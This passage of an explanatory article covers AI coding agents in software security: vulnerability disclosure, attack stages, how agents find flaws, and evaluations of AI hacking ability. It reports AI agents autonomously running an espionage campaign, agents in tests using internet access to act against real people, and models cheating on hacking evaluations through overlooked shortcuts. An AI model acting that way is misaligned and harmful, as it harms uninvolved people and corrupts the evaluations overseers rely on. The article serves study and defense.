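# Misuse of AI coding systems for hacking, and AI's effect on software security

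## Vulnerabilities, attacks and coding agents

Software security is the work of preventing unauthorized use of programs and the machines and networks that run them. Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of them give attackers a way in. For a long time, finding and exploiting these mistakes took skills that few people had. AI systems that write and run code now do much of that work. They can search a program for mistakes, build an attack on one of them, and operate inside the victim's network after the attack succeeds. The people who maintain software can use the same systems to find and fix the mistakes before attackers do. How much each side gains depends on how flaws are discovered, how attacks unfold, and what the AI does at each stage.

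### The life of a vulnerability

In an invented example, a small company sells a program that clinics use to book appointments online. In one update, a programmer rewrites the page that shows a patient's bookings. The old page checked that the visitor had logged in and that the booking belonged to that visitor. The new page checks only the login, so anyone with an account can read other people's bookings. The page still works for honest patients, so nobody notices the flaw, and two thousand clinics install the update.

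The missing check is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Formal definitions are narrower. The CVE Program is a voluntary international effort that keeps the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, whose entries are called CVEs. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit in a way that harms "confidentiality, integrity, or availability", which roughly means reading data, altering it or stopping a service. An insecure factory setting usually counts as a vulnerability, but a misspelt button is only a bug. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A short procedure would be enough to exploit the booking flaw, whereas an exploit for a flaw deep in an operating system can be an intricate program that takes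 an expert weeks to write.

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes what normally happens next. (CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center, has helped people who find vulnerabilities work with software companies since 1988.) Suppose a security researcher finds the booking flaw while making a dental appointment. The researcher reports it to the company, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the company does not answer. An analyst at the company confirms that the report is accurate and ranks it against the others in the queue. Programmers write and test a patch, or fix, which is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The company then publicly announces the flaw and the patch. Finally, the clinics install the patch, which gives them no protection until then.

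The CVE entry comes late in this sequence. An authorised organisation, often the software's own supplier, assigns the flaw an identifier and ideally publishes the record when the flaw first becomes public. Many disclosure policies include an embargo, a period in which the finder keeps the flaw secret while the supplier works on a patch. MITRE, the American non-profit that acts as the assigner of last resort, does not publish records for flaws that are still secret. The catalogue therefore counts only the flaws that people have found and disclosed. A jump in CVE entries can mean either that software has got worse or that people have got better at finding flaws.

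An attacker can exploit the flaw before or after it is patched. One who notices the missing check before the researcher does can read bookings for months. The flaw is then a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no patch exists when attackers find or use it. The danger continues after the researcher reports the flaw, because an attacker may find it independently or steal the report while the company is still writing the patch. Once the flaw and its patch are published, the clinics know they must update, but attackers can also locate the flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch to see which lines changed. The flaw is now an n-day, which means it is publicly known and patched but still present wherever nobody has installed the patch. If some clinics take two months to update, attackers who did not discover the flaw themselves can use it against those clinics during that time.

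This is the argument for an embargo. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* notes that knowledge of a flaw can increase the attacker's advantage when the people running the software have no remedy. Secrecy also carries a risk, because the clinics keep running a program that someone may already be exploiting.

AI can speed up any step on this path, for attackers or defenders. But the steps depend on one another, so finding vulnerabilities faster does little to protect the clinics if the reports then wait in a backlog for an analyst, or if nobody installs the patch.

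### The stages of an attack

For a criminal group that wants to lock a clinic's computers and demand a ransom, using a flaw is only one part of the attack. Intrusions usually pass through four stages, which the table matches to the names that security professionals use.

| Stage | What the attacker does | ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns about the victim; prepares tools and accounts | Reconnaissance, resource development |
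| Entry | Gains a first foothold through a flaw, a stolen password, a deceptive email or a supplier the victim trusts | Initial access, execution |
| Spread | Keeps the foothold, avoids notice, collects passwords, reaches other machines | Persistence, privilege escalation, stealth, defense impairment, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, command and control |
| Theft or damage | Copies data out, or encrypts or destroys it | Collection, exfiltration, impact |

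ATT&CK is MITRE's public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". For example, the tactic "credential access" means stealing passwords and other login details, and each known way of doing so is a technique. MITRE started the catalogue in 2013 and builds it mainly from public reports of real incidents. It serves mainly as a common vocabulary. Two companies that describe their intrusions in ATT&CK terms can tell whether the attackers used the same methods, and a security team can work out which techniques its alarms would miss.

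The four stages are a simplification. Attackers skip steps and go back to earlier ones, and MITRE deliberately leaves its tactics unordered. The number of tactics depends on the edition. Older texts, such as Packt's *MITRE ATT&CK®*, list fourteen. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April record the split of "defense evasion" into stealth and defense impairment. The October edition has fifteen tactics and 227 techniques for company networks and cloud services, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month.

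MITRE's ATT&CK framework records what attackers do, but it has covered less about who or what decides their next move. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had banned for malicious hacking. The most dangerous actor, which was behind an espionage campaign, used about as many techniques as dozens of moderately dangerous actors each did. The campaign stood out because an AI agent chained the techniques together, which ATT&CK had no entry for at the time. MITRE has since added AI-enabled techniques in the October edition.

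### What a coding agent is

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, writes code, runs commands and acts on the results over many steps. It can do this because ordinary software around the model, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this text to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command. If the reply is a tool request, the scaffold carries it out, adds the output to the text and sends everything back so the model can use the result. The loop repeats until the model produces a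 final answer. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

Suppose the booking company gives its agent the researcher's report and asks for a repair. The agent searches for the faulty page, reads it, and writes a test in which one patient requests another's booking. The test returns the booking, which confirms the flaw. The agent adds the missing check and runs the test again, and this time the page blocks the request. It then runs the program's other tests to see whether the repair has broken anything else.

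Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and each model can handle only a limited number at once. When a long job nears that limit, the scaffold replaces the history with a summary, which can lose details. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file because instructions from early in a session may get lost. Token counts also measure how much work someone allows a model to do on a task, and therefore what the task costs.

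A model's test results depend on its scaffold and its token allowance, and the scaffold can make a large difference. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised average success on a standard set of software repair tasks by almost 40% compared with the best model in a minimal scaffold. The gap later showed signs of closing, but the institute could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the test had become too easy.

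Programming suits this loop because a computer can check code by compiling it and running tests, which it can't do for an essay or a business plan. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* says more generally that an agent can verify its own work more easily when the checks are more quantitative. Much security work can be checked in a similar way, for example by seeing whether a strange input crashes a program or whether a login attempt succeeds. An agent can try a thousand ideas on a private copy of a program and keep the one that works, without a human judging the results.

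The advantage has limits. A passing test proves only what the test covers, and deciding whether a real flaw matters still takes judgement. A live network is also harder to attack than a private copy, because the attacker sees only part of it and a failed attempt may set off an alarm.

Most of these skills are dual-use, meaning that attackers and defenders both need them. To repair the booking page, the company's agent first had to show that one patient could read another's data, and a thief would start the same way. Companies also pay specialists, known as penetration testers, to break into their systems and report how they did it. Some tasks mainly serve one side, since hardly anyone has an innocent reason to write ransomware and installing patches is of little use to an attacker. For many other tasks, the only difference between legitimate work and an attack is whether the system's owner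 agreed, and a model often can't reliably tell that from the code and the request.

### Three degrees of AI involvement

News of "AI-powered" attacks covers very different events, and it helps to ask how much the AI actually did.

The AI used in an attack may only have advised a person, who asked how a piece of software works or had a model draft a script or a deceptive email, then did everything else by hand. Or the AI may have carried out steps under direction, scanning the machines the attacker pointed to, writing and running the code, and reporting back while the person chose what came next. Or it may have run most of the operation alone. In that case, a person names the target and the aim and perhaps approves a few large decisions, while the agent picks the steps, reads the results and changes course when something fails. Guru and colleagues draw the same contrast when they describe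 the espionage campaign's AI as an "autonomous operator" and no longer an advisor.

Other scales classify attacks slightly differently. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, from the British security company Sophos, separates AI-generated, AI-augmented and AI-orchestrated attacks. In an AI-orchestrated attack, a human sets the goal and the AI directs the attack. Sophos classes malware that queries a model for its next commands as AI-augmented. This corresponds most closely to steps under direction, even though nobody operates the malware as it runs, because its author fixed the plan beforehand. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) has a finer scale, modelled on the one for self-driving cars. Its top level, an AI that handles every security task in all conditions without a human, was "aspirational" in June 2025, and most existing tools were at the middle levels.

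AI-orchestrated attacks mostly stayed in the laboratory for some time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, people and AI working together remained the dominant pattern in both research and practice. Sophos, writing after June 2026, still considered AI-orchestrated attacks rare outside the laboratory.

The degree of automation can change within a single attack. Sophos points out that an intruder may get in by hand and then leave the rest to an agent. A high degree of automation also does not necessarily mean a large uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. A beginner who gets good advice may gain more than an expert who automates a familiar routine. Outsiders often cannot tell how automated an attack was. The AI's developer may have a record of the whole exchange, but the victim has only the traces on its machines,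 and a script looks much the same whether a person or an agent ran it.

### From code completion to restricted models

Programmers first used AI in their everyday work for code completion. In June 2021 GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, released a preview of Copilot, which suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. By 2023 chat assistants such as ChatGPT could explain a program, look for mistakes in it and write a new one on request. Anyone could now get programming advice, but they still had to copy the code out, run it and paste the errors back.

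Coding agents can run code themselves, so users no longer had to copy it from a chatbot. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April. The models had also improved. The AI Security Institute tracks their time horizon on hacking-related tasks, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the models complete half the time. The time horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

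In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted the release of certain models because of their hacking ability. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit flaws nearly as well as the most skilled humans, and a programme that gave selected companies access to it for defence. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, according to a statement the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

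OpenAI, by contrast, had already released GPT-5.5, which Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) described as nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs. On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a variant restricted to vetted defenders.

By the autumn, people were worried about the scaffolds around the models as well as the models themselves. On 16 November, Geller (2026) reported in *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns* that Google had joined other prominent authorities in warning organisations about a new generation of automated hacking tools.

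## How AI systems find flaws in software

Programmers had automatic tools for finding flaws long before language models, and AI systems still rely on those tools. Each older method misses certain flaws, and many of the flaws that language models have found are ones those methods missed.

### Review, static analysis and fuzzing

The oldest method is to have a person read the code. A good reviewer knows what the program is for, so someone reviewing the booking company's update could notice that the new page no longer checks whose bookings it shows. But reading is slow and large programs have millions of lines, so reviewers concentrate on the parts that look risky. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviewers also skip important files because they assume somebody must have checked them already.

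Static analysis tools check code against a set of rules without running it. One rule might flag every place where a program copies data of unknown length into a space of fixed size. The tools cover a whole program quickly, but they detect only the patterns in their rules, and many of their warnings are false alarms because code elsewhere already prevents the problem. They also miss flaws that arise from the combination of separate pieces of code. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), an account by the Chrome browser's security team, describes code that is safe on its own until a small, unrelated change elsewhere makes it dangerous.

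Fuzzing means feeding a program random inputs until it crashes. Modern fuzzers usually start from valid samples, alter them, and keep the altered versions that reach new parts of the code. Programmers often pair a fuzzer with a sanitizer, which is built into a test copy of the program and stops it as soon as it misuses memory. A crash is solid evidence of a flaw, so fuzzing raises few false alarms. But random changes rarely produce a valid spreadsheet or compressed file, and the program rejects most bad inputs before they reach the faulty code. Fuzzers also detect only crashes and similar failures, so they would miss a flaw that lets a booking page show a stranger's appointments without crashing.

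Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested how many flaws fuzzing finds by itself. They took 63 flaws from a competition for AI systems and ran a standard fuzzer on each affected program three times, for up to six hours each time. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in programs written in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The Java programs required more elaborate inputs, and many of their flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

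### From suspicion to report

An AI system searches for flaws with the same loop that a coding agent uses to repair a program. In the version that Carlini and colleagues used at Anthropic, the agent gets a copy of the program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet, and a short request to find a vulnerability. It reads the code until it suspects a flaw, for instance that the program uses a length stated in an incoming message without checking it. Then it runs the program on an input that should trigger the flaw. If nothing happens, the agent adjusts the input, examines the running program more closely, or drops the idea. If the input triggers the flaw, the agent writes a report with the steps to reproduce it.

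Another copy of the model then reads the report and checks whether the flaw is real and important. This removes findings that are technically correct but would affect almost nobody. To cover a large program, the researchers run many agents in parallel on different files, starting with those most likely to contain flaws.

Models do well where fuzzers get stuck because models can work out from the code what a valid input looks like and write one. They also make fuzzers more useful. In the competition that Zhang and colleagues studied, five of the seven finalist teams passed their models' trial inputs, including the failed ones, to a fuzzer, hoping the fuzzer would turn a near miss into a crash.

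### Why an automatic check matters

Without the testing step, AI searches produced too many false alarms to be useful. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes early experiments in which models such as GPT-4 read risky parts of the Firefox browser's code without running it. The results were promising, but checking the false alarms would have taken too much work. A model can write a convincing account of a flaw that doesn't exist, and maintainers can't tell until they investigate. Sending such a report takes almost no effort, but Google says that assessing a single security report at Chrome used to take 5 to 30 minutes or more.

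If an agent has to produce an input that sets off a sanitizer, most of its wrong guesses are filtered out before a person sees them, because a persuasive argument can't make a sound program crash. Carlini and colleagues reported 112 Firefox flaws found this way with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, all of which turned out to be real.

The competition also tested how well AI systems judge static-analysis reports. Organisers gave the teams 13 reports, eight of them valid. Two teams that mainly asked a model for a verdict got ten and nine right, according to Zhang and colleagues. Calling every report valid would have got eight right. Two other teams mostly waited until one of their own crashing inputs matched a report. They made no mistakes, but one answered seven reports and the other only one. The overall winner also relied on matching, and wrongly matched its crashes to two invalid reports.

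Automatic checks can reject real flaws too. Some of the competing systems ran each test only once, so they discarded a flaw that crashed the program only on the second run. A crash also doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Mozilla rates a flaw's severity by the kind of crash it causes and generally doesn't build an exploit to check. One serious flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of defence.

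### Flaws that cause no crash

Some flaws are logic errors, in which the code runs as written but breaks a rule the program was supposed to enforce. To notice the missing check on the booking page, for example, a reader has to know that patients should see only their own appointments. A model can often infer such rules from the names, comments and documentation around the code. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reliably distinguishes what code does from what it is meant to do, and recognises, for example, that a login function should admit only authorised users. It found many logic errors in web applications, as well as mistakes in cryptography libraries that would let an attacker forge certificates or read encrypted messages.

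These findings are harder to confirm because there is no crash to prove them, and the researchers acknowledge losing their near-perfect check. An agent could still test the booking page as the company's repair agent did, but the test works only if the agent has understood the rule correctly. A receptionist, for example, is supposed to see everyone's bookings. Chrome's developers deal with this by writing down which parts of the browser may trust which others, and a separate "critic" agent consults those notes.

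### Big Sleep

Big Sleep, an agent built by Google's Project Zero security researchers and its AI laboratory DeepMind, found its first real flaw in October 2024, in the database engine SQLite. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

People first collected recent changes to SQLite, removed the trivial ones, and had the agent look for related problems that the changes might have left unfixed. This narrower search suits a model better than an open-ended one, because where there is one flaw, there are often similar ones. The agent, which used the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, then worked alone. It read the code and built a test, which failed because a component was missing, then wrote another that crashed the program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official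 release.

The team also checked whether fuzzing could have found the SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found. SQLite's usual fuzzing set-ups had either left out the relevant component or used an older version of it, so their failure to find the flaw was not a fair test of fuzzing. The researchers then ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw, although they conceded that this fuzzer was poorly suited to database queries. They thought a fuzzer made for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. A single success is also not enough to estimate how often the agent was wrong.

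In July 2025 Google Cloud announced that the AI agent Big Sleep had helped stop an attack before it began. Techzine reported that Google's threat analysts had seen signs that someone was preparing to exploit a flaw in SQLite but could not identify the flaw, and that Big Sleep found it. The evidence about the attackers' plans comes only from Google.

Big Sleep and CodeMender, an agent that also writes fixes, now check changes to Chrome every 24 hours. In May 2026, these checks kept more than 20 flaws out of the released browser. A newer agent that used Gemini to search the whole browser found a flaw more than 13 years old. Chrome versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. That total covers bugs from every source, including outside researchers, so it doesn't show how many the AI found. Google still considers fuzzing especially effective for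 flaws that arise when distant parts of the browser interact.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge gives a clearer measure because its organisers knew where most of the flaws were. DARPA, a US Defense Department research agency, ran the two-year competition for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, held in August 2025, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

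The organisers had prepared 63 known flaws. They wrote most of them by hand, basing them on old vulnerabilities, so that no model could reproduce the answer from its training data. They also supplied the entry points through which the systems could test each program. The teams built their systems beforehand and could not intervene during the final. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program fail.

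Together the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws, or 86%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. But some flaws in the final were easier to find than others. The fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues ran found 34 of them, though it had the advantage of testing only the affected parts of each program. The AI systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java. Zhang and colleagues credit this mainly to the language models, but note that for 15 of the 22, the task had pointed the systems to a recent change in the code. Several systems also broke down partway through the final. A system that reliably applied standard techniques to the end would have placed in the top three.

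Every system missed the same two flaws, which were hidden behind encryption and similar transformations where the models kept getting the exact computations wrong. In one Java program, a shallow flaw made the software hang so often that the systems could not reach the deeper ones.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten projects. DARPA (2024) had reported only one from the semifinal.

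DARPA's widely quoted cost of about $152 is per task, not per flaw found. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task success" could be a proof of a flaw, a patch, a verdict on a report or a bundle of these. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by the 72 planted and real flaws in DARPA's count gives roughly $5,000 per flaw, although that money also paid for the patches.

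Accuracy varied between teams. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, put its own accuracy at over 90%. Theori, which came third, had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties for wrong submissions put it behind. These figures count both faulty patches and false claims about flaws as errors.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview in early 2026 were much less restricted. The researchers chose the programs and started the agents, and the model found almost all the flaws without further help. Professional security contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers.

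One of the flaws was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine over the network, and OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it. Finding it required noticing that two harmless-looking mistakes became dangerous when a very large number overflowed. The search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and turned up several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Carlini and colleagues also describe a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers had fuzzed heavily for years, but they judged that attackers would struggle to exploit it.

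The model produced reports of thousands more serious flaws, but outsiders could check very few of them because more than 99% had no patch in April and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published digital fingerprints of some of the reports. These will let it prove later that it had those files in April, but not that they were correct.

Mozilla's work on Firefox offers better evidence, because Mozilla had to fix the bugs the model found. Mythos Preview identified 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150, of which Mozilla rated 180 high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The model worked inside a system Mozilla's engineers had already built and tuned with earlier models. People helped choose where it should look, and more than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort to fix Firefox's security bugs. The logs also record many failed attempts by the agents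 to use a family of attacks that Mozilla had earlier blocked by redesigning part of the browser.

### How many findings hold up

In April, Anthropic reported that its contractors agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. It reported a less favorable result from a larger review in May. By then the model had listed 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They found that 90.6% were real, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. The May review covered only the top ratings, where the model's main possible error was to rate a flaw too high. A maintainer who receives a report marked urgent therefore has good reason to believe that the flaw exists, but less reason to trust its severity rating.

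The security writer Bruce Schneier was unconvinced. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. (Project Glasswing is the name of the restricted-access programme.)

By November, Anthropic's public record contained 37,966 findings, of which 217 had a recorded fix. The company put the share of real flaws at 94.2%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questioned how Anthropic treated 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings when calculating that rate. A duplicate is usually a real flaw that someone has already reported, so it wastes a maintainer's time but doesn't mean the model was wrong. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the criticism with Anthropic's figures and concluded that it was partly right and partly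 based on a misreading. The public record leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and fix quietly.

VulnCheck cites the example of curl, a tool for transferring data, whose maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner that leaves more of the checking to the recipients. Some of the rejected reports may describe real bugs that the maintainers don't consider security problems. Even so, the scanner's reports fared far worse than findings that professionals had screened.

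Newer models also find mostly different flaws. In a test published in November 2026, the security company Echo used the same scaffold to run Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on the same versions of three open-source projects. The models produced 446 findings. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that 121 distinct potential issues remained after the removal of repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and flaws that no attacker could reach. Only one of these issues appeared in all three models' results, and 100 appeared in just one model's results.

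Chance may explain some of the difference, because a model can give different results each time it searches the same code. Chrome's team runs its searches repeatedly for this reason. Either way, when one model finds no flaws, that is weak evidence that a program is safe, since an attacker using another model might find what the first one missed.

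## Tests of hacking ability and what they measure

Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, so evaluators also test whether a model can carry out the rest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) meant its hardest test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, to stay difficult for some time, but two OpenAI models beat it the first time AISI used it. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 of 12, and an unrelated fault cut short the other run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt.

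Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks and defences. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range, working with the security company SpecterOps. The builders of AISI's earlier ranges had deliberately left a weak route for the model to find, but no such route was planted in Zero Energy. The model's objective was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, and it had to work out everything else.

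Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the two successful models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses about the defences, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Headlines focused on the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some also compared those five hours of attacking with the five months AISI spent building the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this does not compare AI attackers with human ones.

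A mistake in the set-up made the test easier than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but they could reach internal systems that should have been closed to them, much like an attacker who had already got into the network. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the models can spread through a network than of how well they can break into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the test doesn't show whether a member of the public could get them to do the same things.

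The lack of internet access and human guidance may also have held the models back. AISI thinks a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve the results, and that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. A failure on a range is weaker evidence about a model's ability than a success, which proves that the model can do the task under those conditions.

### Three kinds of test

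Most tests of hacking ability are short, self-contained tasks. In the common "capture the flag" format, the evaluator hides a secret string in a system and the model scores by retrieving it, so a computer can mark the result. AISI has 96 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest suit an expert with ten or more years of experience. One task might require the model to work out what a program does without its source code, and another to exploit a website. Short tasks are easy to repeat and they isolate particular skills, but a model that does well on them may still fail to combine those skills into an attack.

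Cyber ranges test that combination. "The Last Ones", an AISI range from before Zero Energy, is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model has to keep track of what it has learned, plan ahead and recover from mistakes. Evaluators can give partial credit by counting the steps it completes. But when a model gets stuck, they can't tell from the count whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of the longer task.

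In the most realistic trials, the model works on real software or a live system, sometimes alongside human professionals. The testers haven't planted the flaws, so they don't know how many exist, and a score of zero may mean only that the target was secure. The results are also hard to repeat, because the owner of a live network will want to fix the flaws the first trial exposed.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI used to give agents internet access in some tests because a real attacker would have it. In August 2026, it disclosed that agents had used this access to act against real people, and it paused its highest-risk hacking tests. By 1 October, it had tightened its controls and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

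### How to calculate a time horizon

AISI summarizes the results of its short tasks as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the time for the rest.

The next step is to fit a curve that relates a model's success rate to the length of the task. The usual choice is a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

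P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b log₂ t)))

Here P is the probability of success and t is the human time in minutes. The number a reflects how well the model does on a one-minute task, for which log₂ t is zero. The number b reflects how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula makes this clearer:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b log₂ t

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, and it falls by b each time the task's length doubles. At a 50% success rate the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon satisfies log₂ t = a/b. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon satisfies log₂ t = (a − ln 4)/b. Since ln 4 is about 1.39, the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, by a factor of about 2^(1.39/b).

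METR, a research non-profit, uses the same curve to estimate time horizons for software work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) writes METR's version with the 50% horizon h, instead of a, as one of the two fitted numbers. With base-2 logarithms, a equals b log₂ h, so the formulas are identical. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes the same inputs and kind of estimate but gives no formula for the curve, so AISI's exact method may differ.

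A model's horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Its 50% horizon would be about 42 minutes if b were 1 and about 109 minutes if b were 0.5. The 16-minute estimate is therefore compatible with the 50% horizon of over an hour that AISI reported for mid-2025.

The horizon also depends on which tasks are tested. A model with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes will fail some tasks that an expert finishes in five minutes and complete others that take an expert hours. The estimate describes average performance on tasks like those in AISI's set, which cover only some of the skills required for a real attack.

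### How fast the horizon has grown

In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons for hacking tasks were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. Horizons would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in a year at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one. After a year, a 16-minute horizon would therefore reach about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

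The faster estimate does not depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. METR's results for software tasks over a similar period implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both of AISI's trend lines, and in May AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

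By then AISI's short tasks were becoming too easy to help answer that question. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well after AISI removed the token limit. Finding the task length at which success drops to 80% requires tasks that the model sometimes fails. Without enough failures, a horizon a little above 12 hours fits the data about as well as one many times longer. AISI also had few human timings for the six longest tasks, so the lengths of those tasks were uncertain too.

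Models have also reached the top score on other benchmarks. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. In July 2026 it could still distinguish the leading models, and AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, used it in a joint test described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In September GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in OpenAI's testing, SecurityWeek reported. The benchmark therefore cannot measure whether a later model is better than GPT-6 Astra.

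### Token limits and cheating

AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates time horizons. The limit keeps results comparable between old and new models, and it makes the latest models fail often enough for AISI to calculate a time horizon for them. But the resulting time horizons understate what these models can do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, and it thinks performance would probably keep improving with more.

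*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined how much such limits matter. For hacking, it used AISI's results on "The Last Ones" and on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens for each attempt at a short task. Higher limits substantially improved scores. Across the study's seven benchmarks, which also covered mathematics, medicine and programming, newer models usually scored higher with a high limit because they could use the extra tokens to solve harder problems. A test with a low, fixed limit may therefore understate both how good models are and how fast they are improving.

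The researchers recommend publishing the whole curve of success against tokens used, because the low end shows what someone with little money could do and the high end shows what a well-funded group could do. In these hacking tests, the models were told whether they had succeeded and could try again after a failure. Although lenient for a test, this setup is fairly realistic, because an intruder can usually see whether a login worked.

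Cheating can inflate scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. If a model gets the hidden string through a shortcut that the evaluator overlooked, automatic marking credits it with a skill it never used. Cheating is hard to define exactly in hacking tests, because good attackers also find ways in that the builders overlooked. To tell whether a model cheated or used the skill being tested, evaluators have to read the records of the runs as well as the scores.

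### How much ten attempts can show

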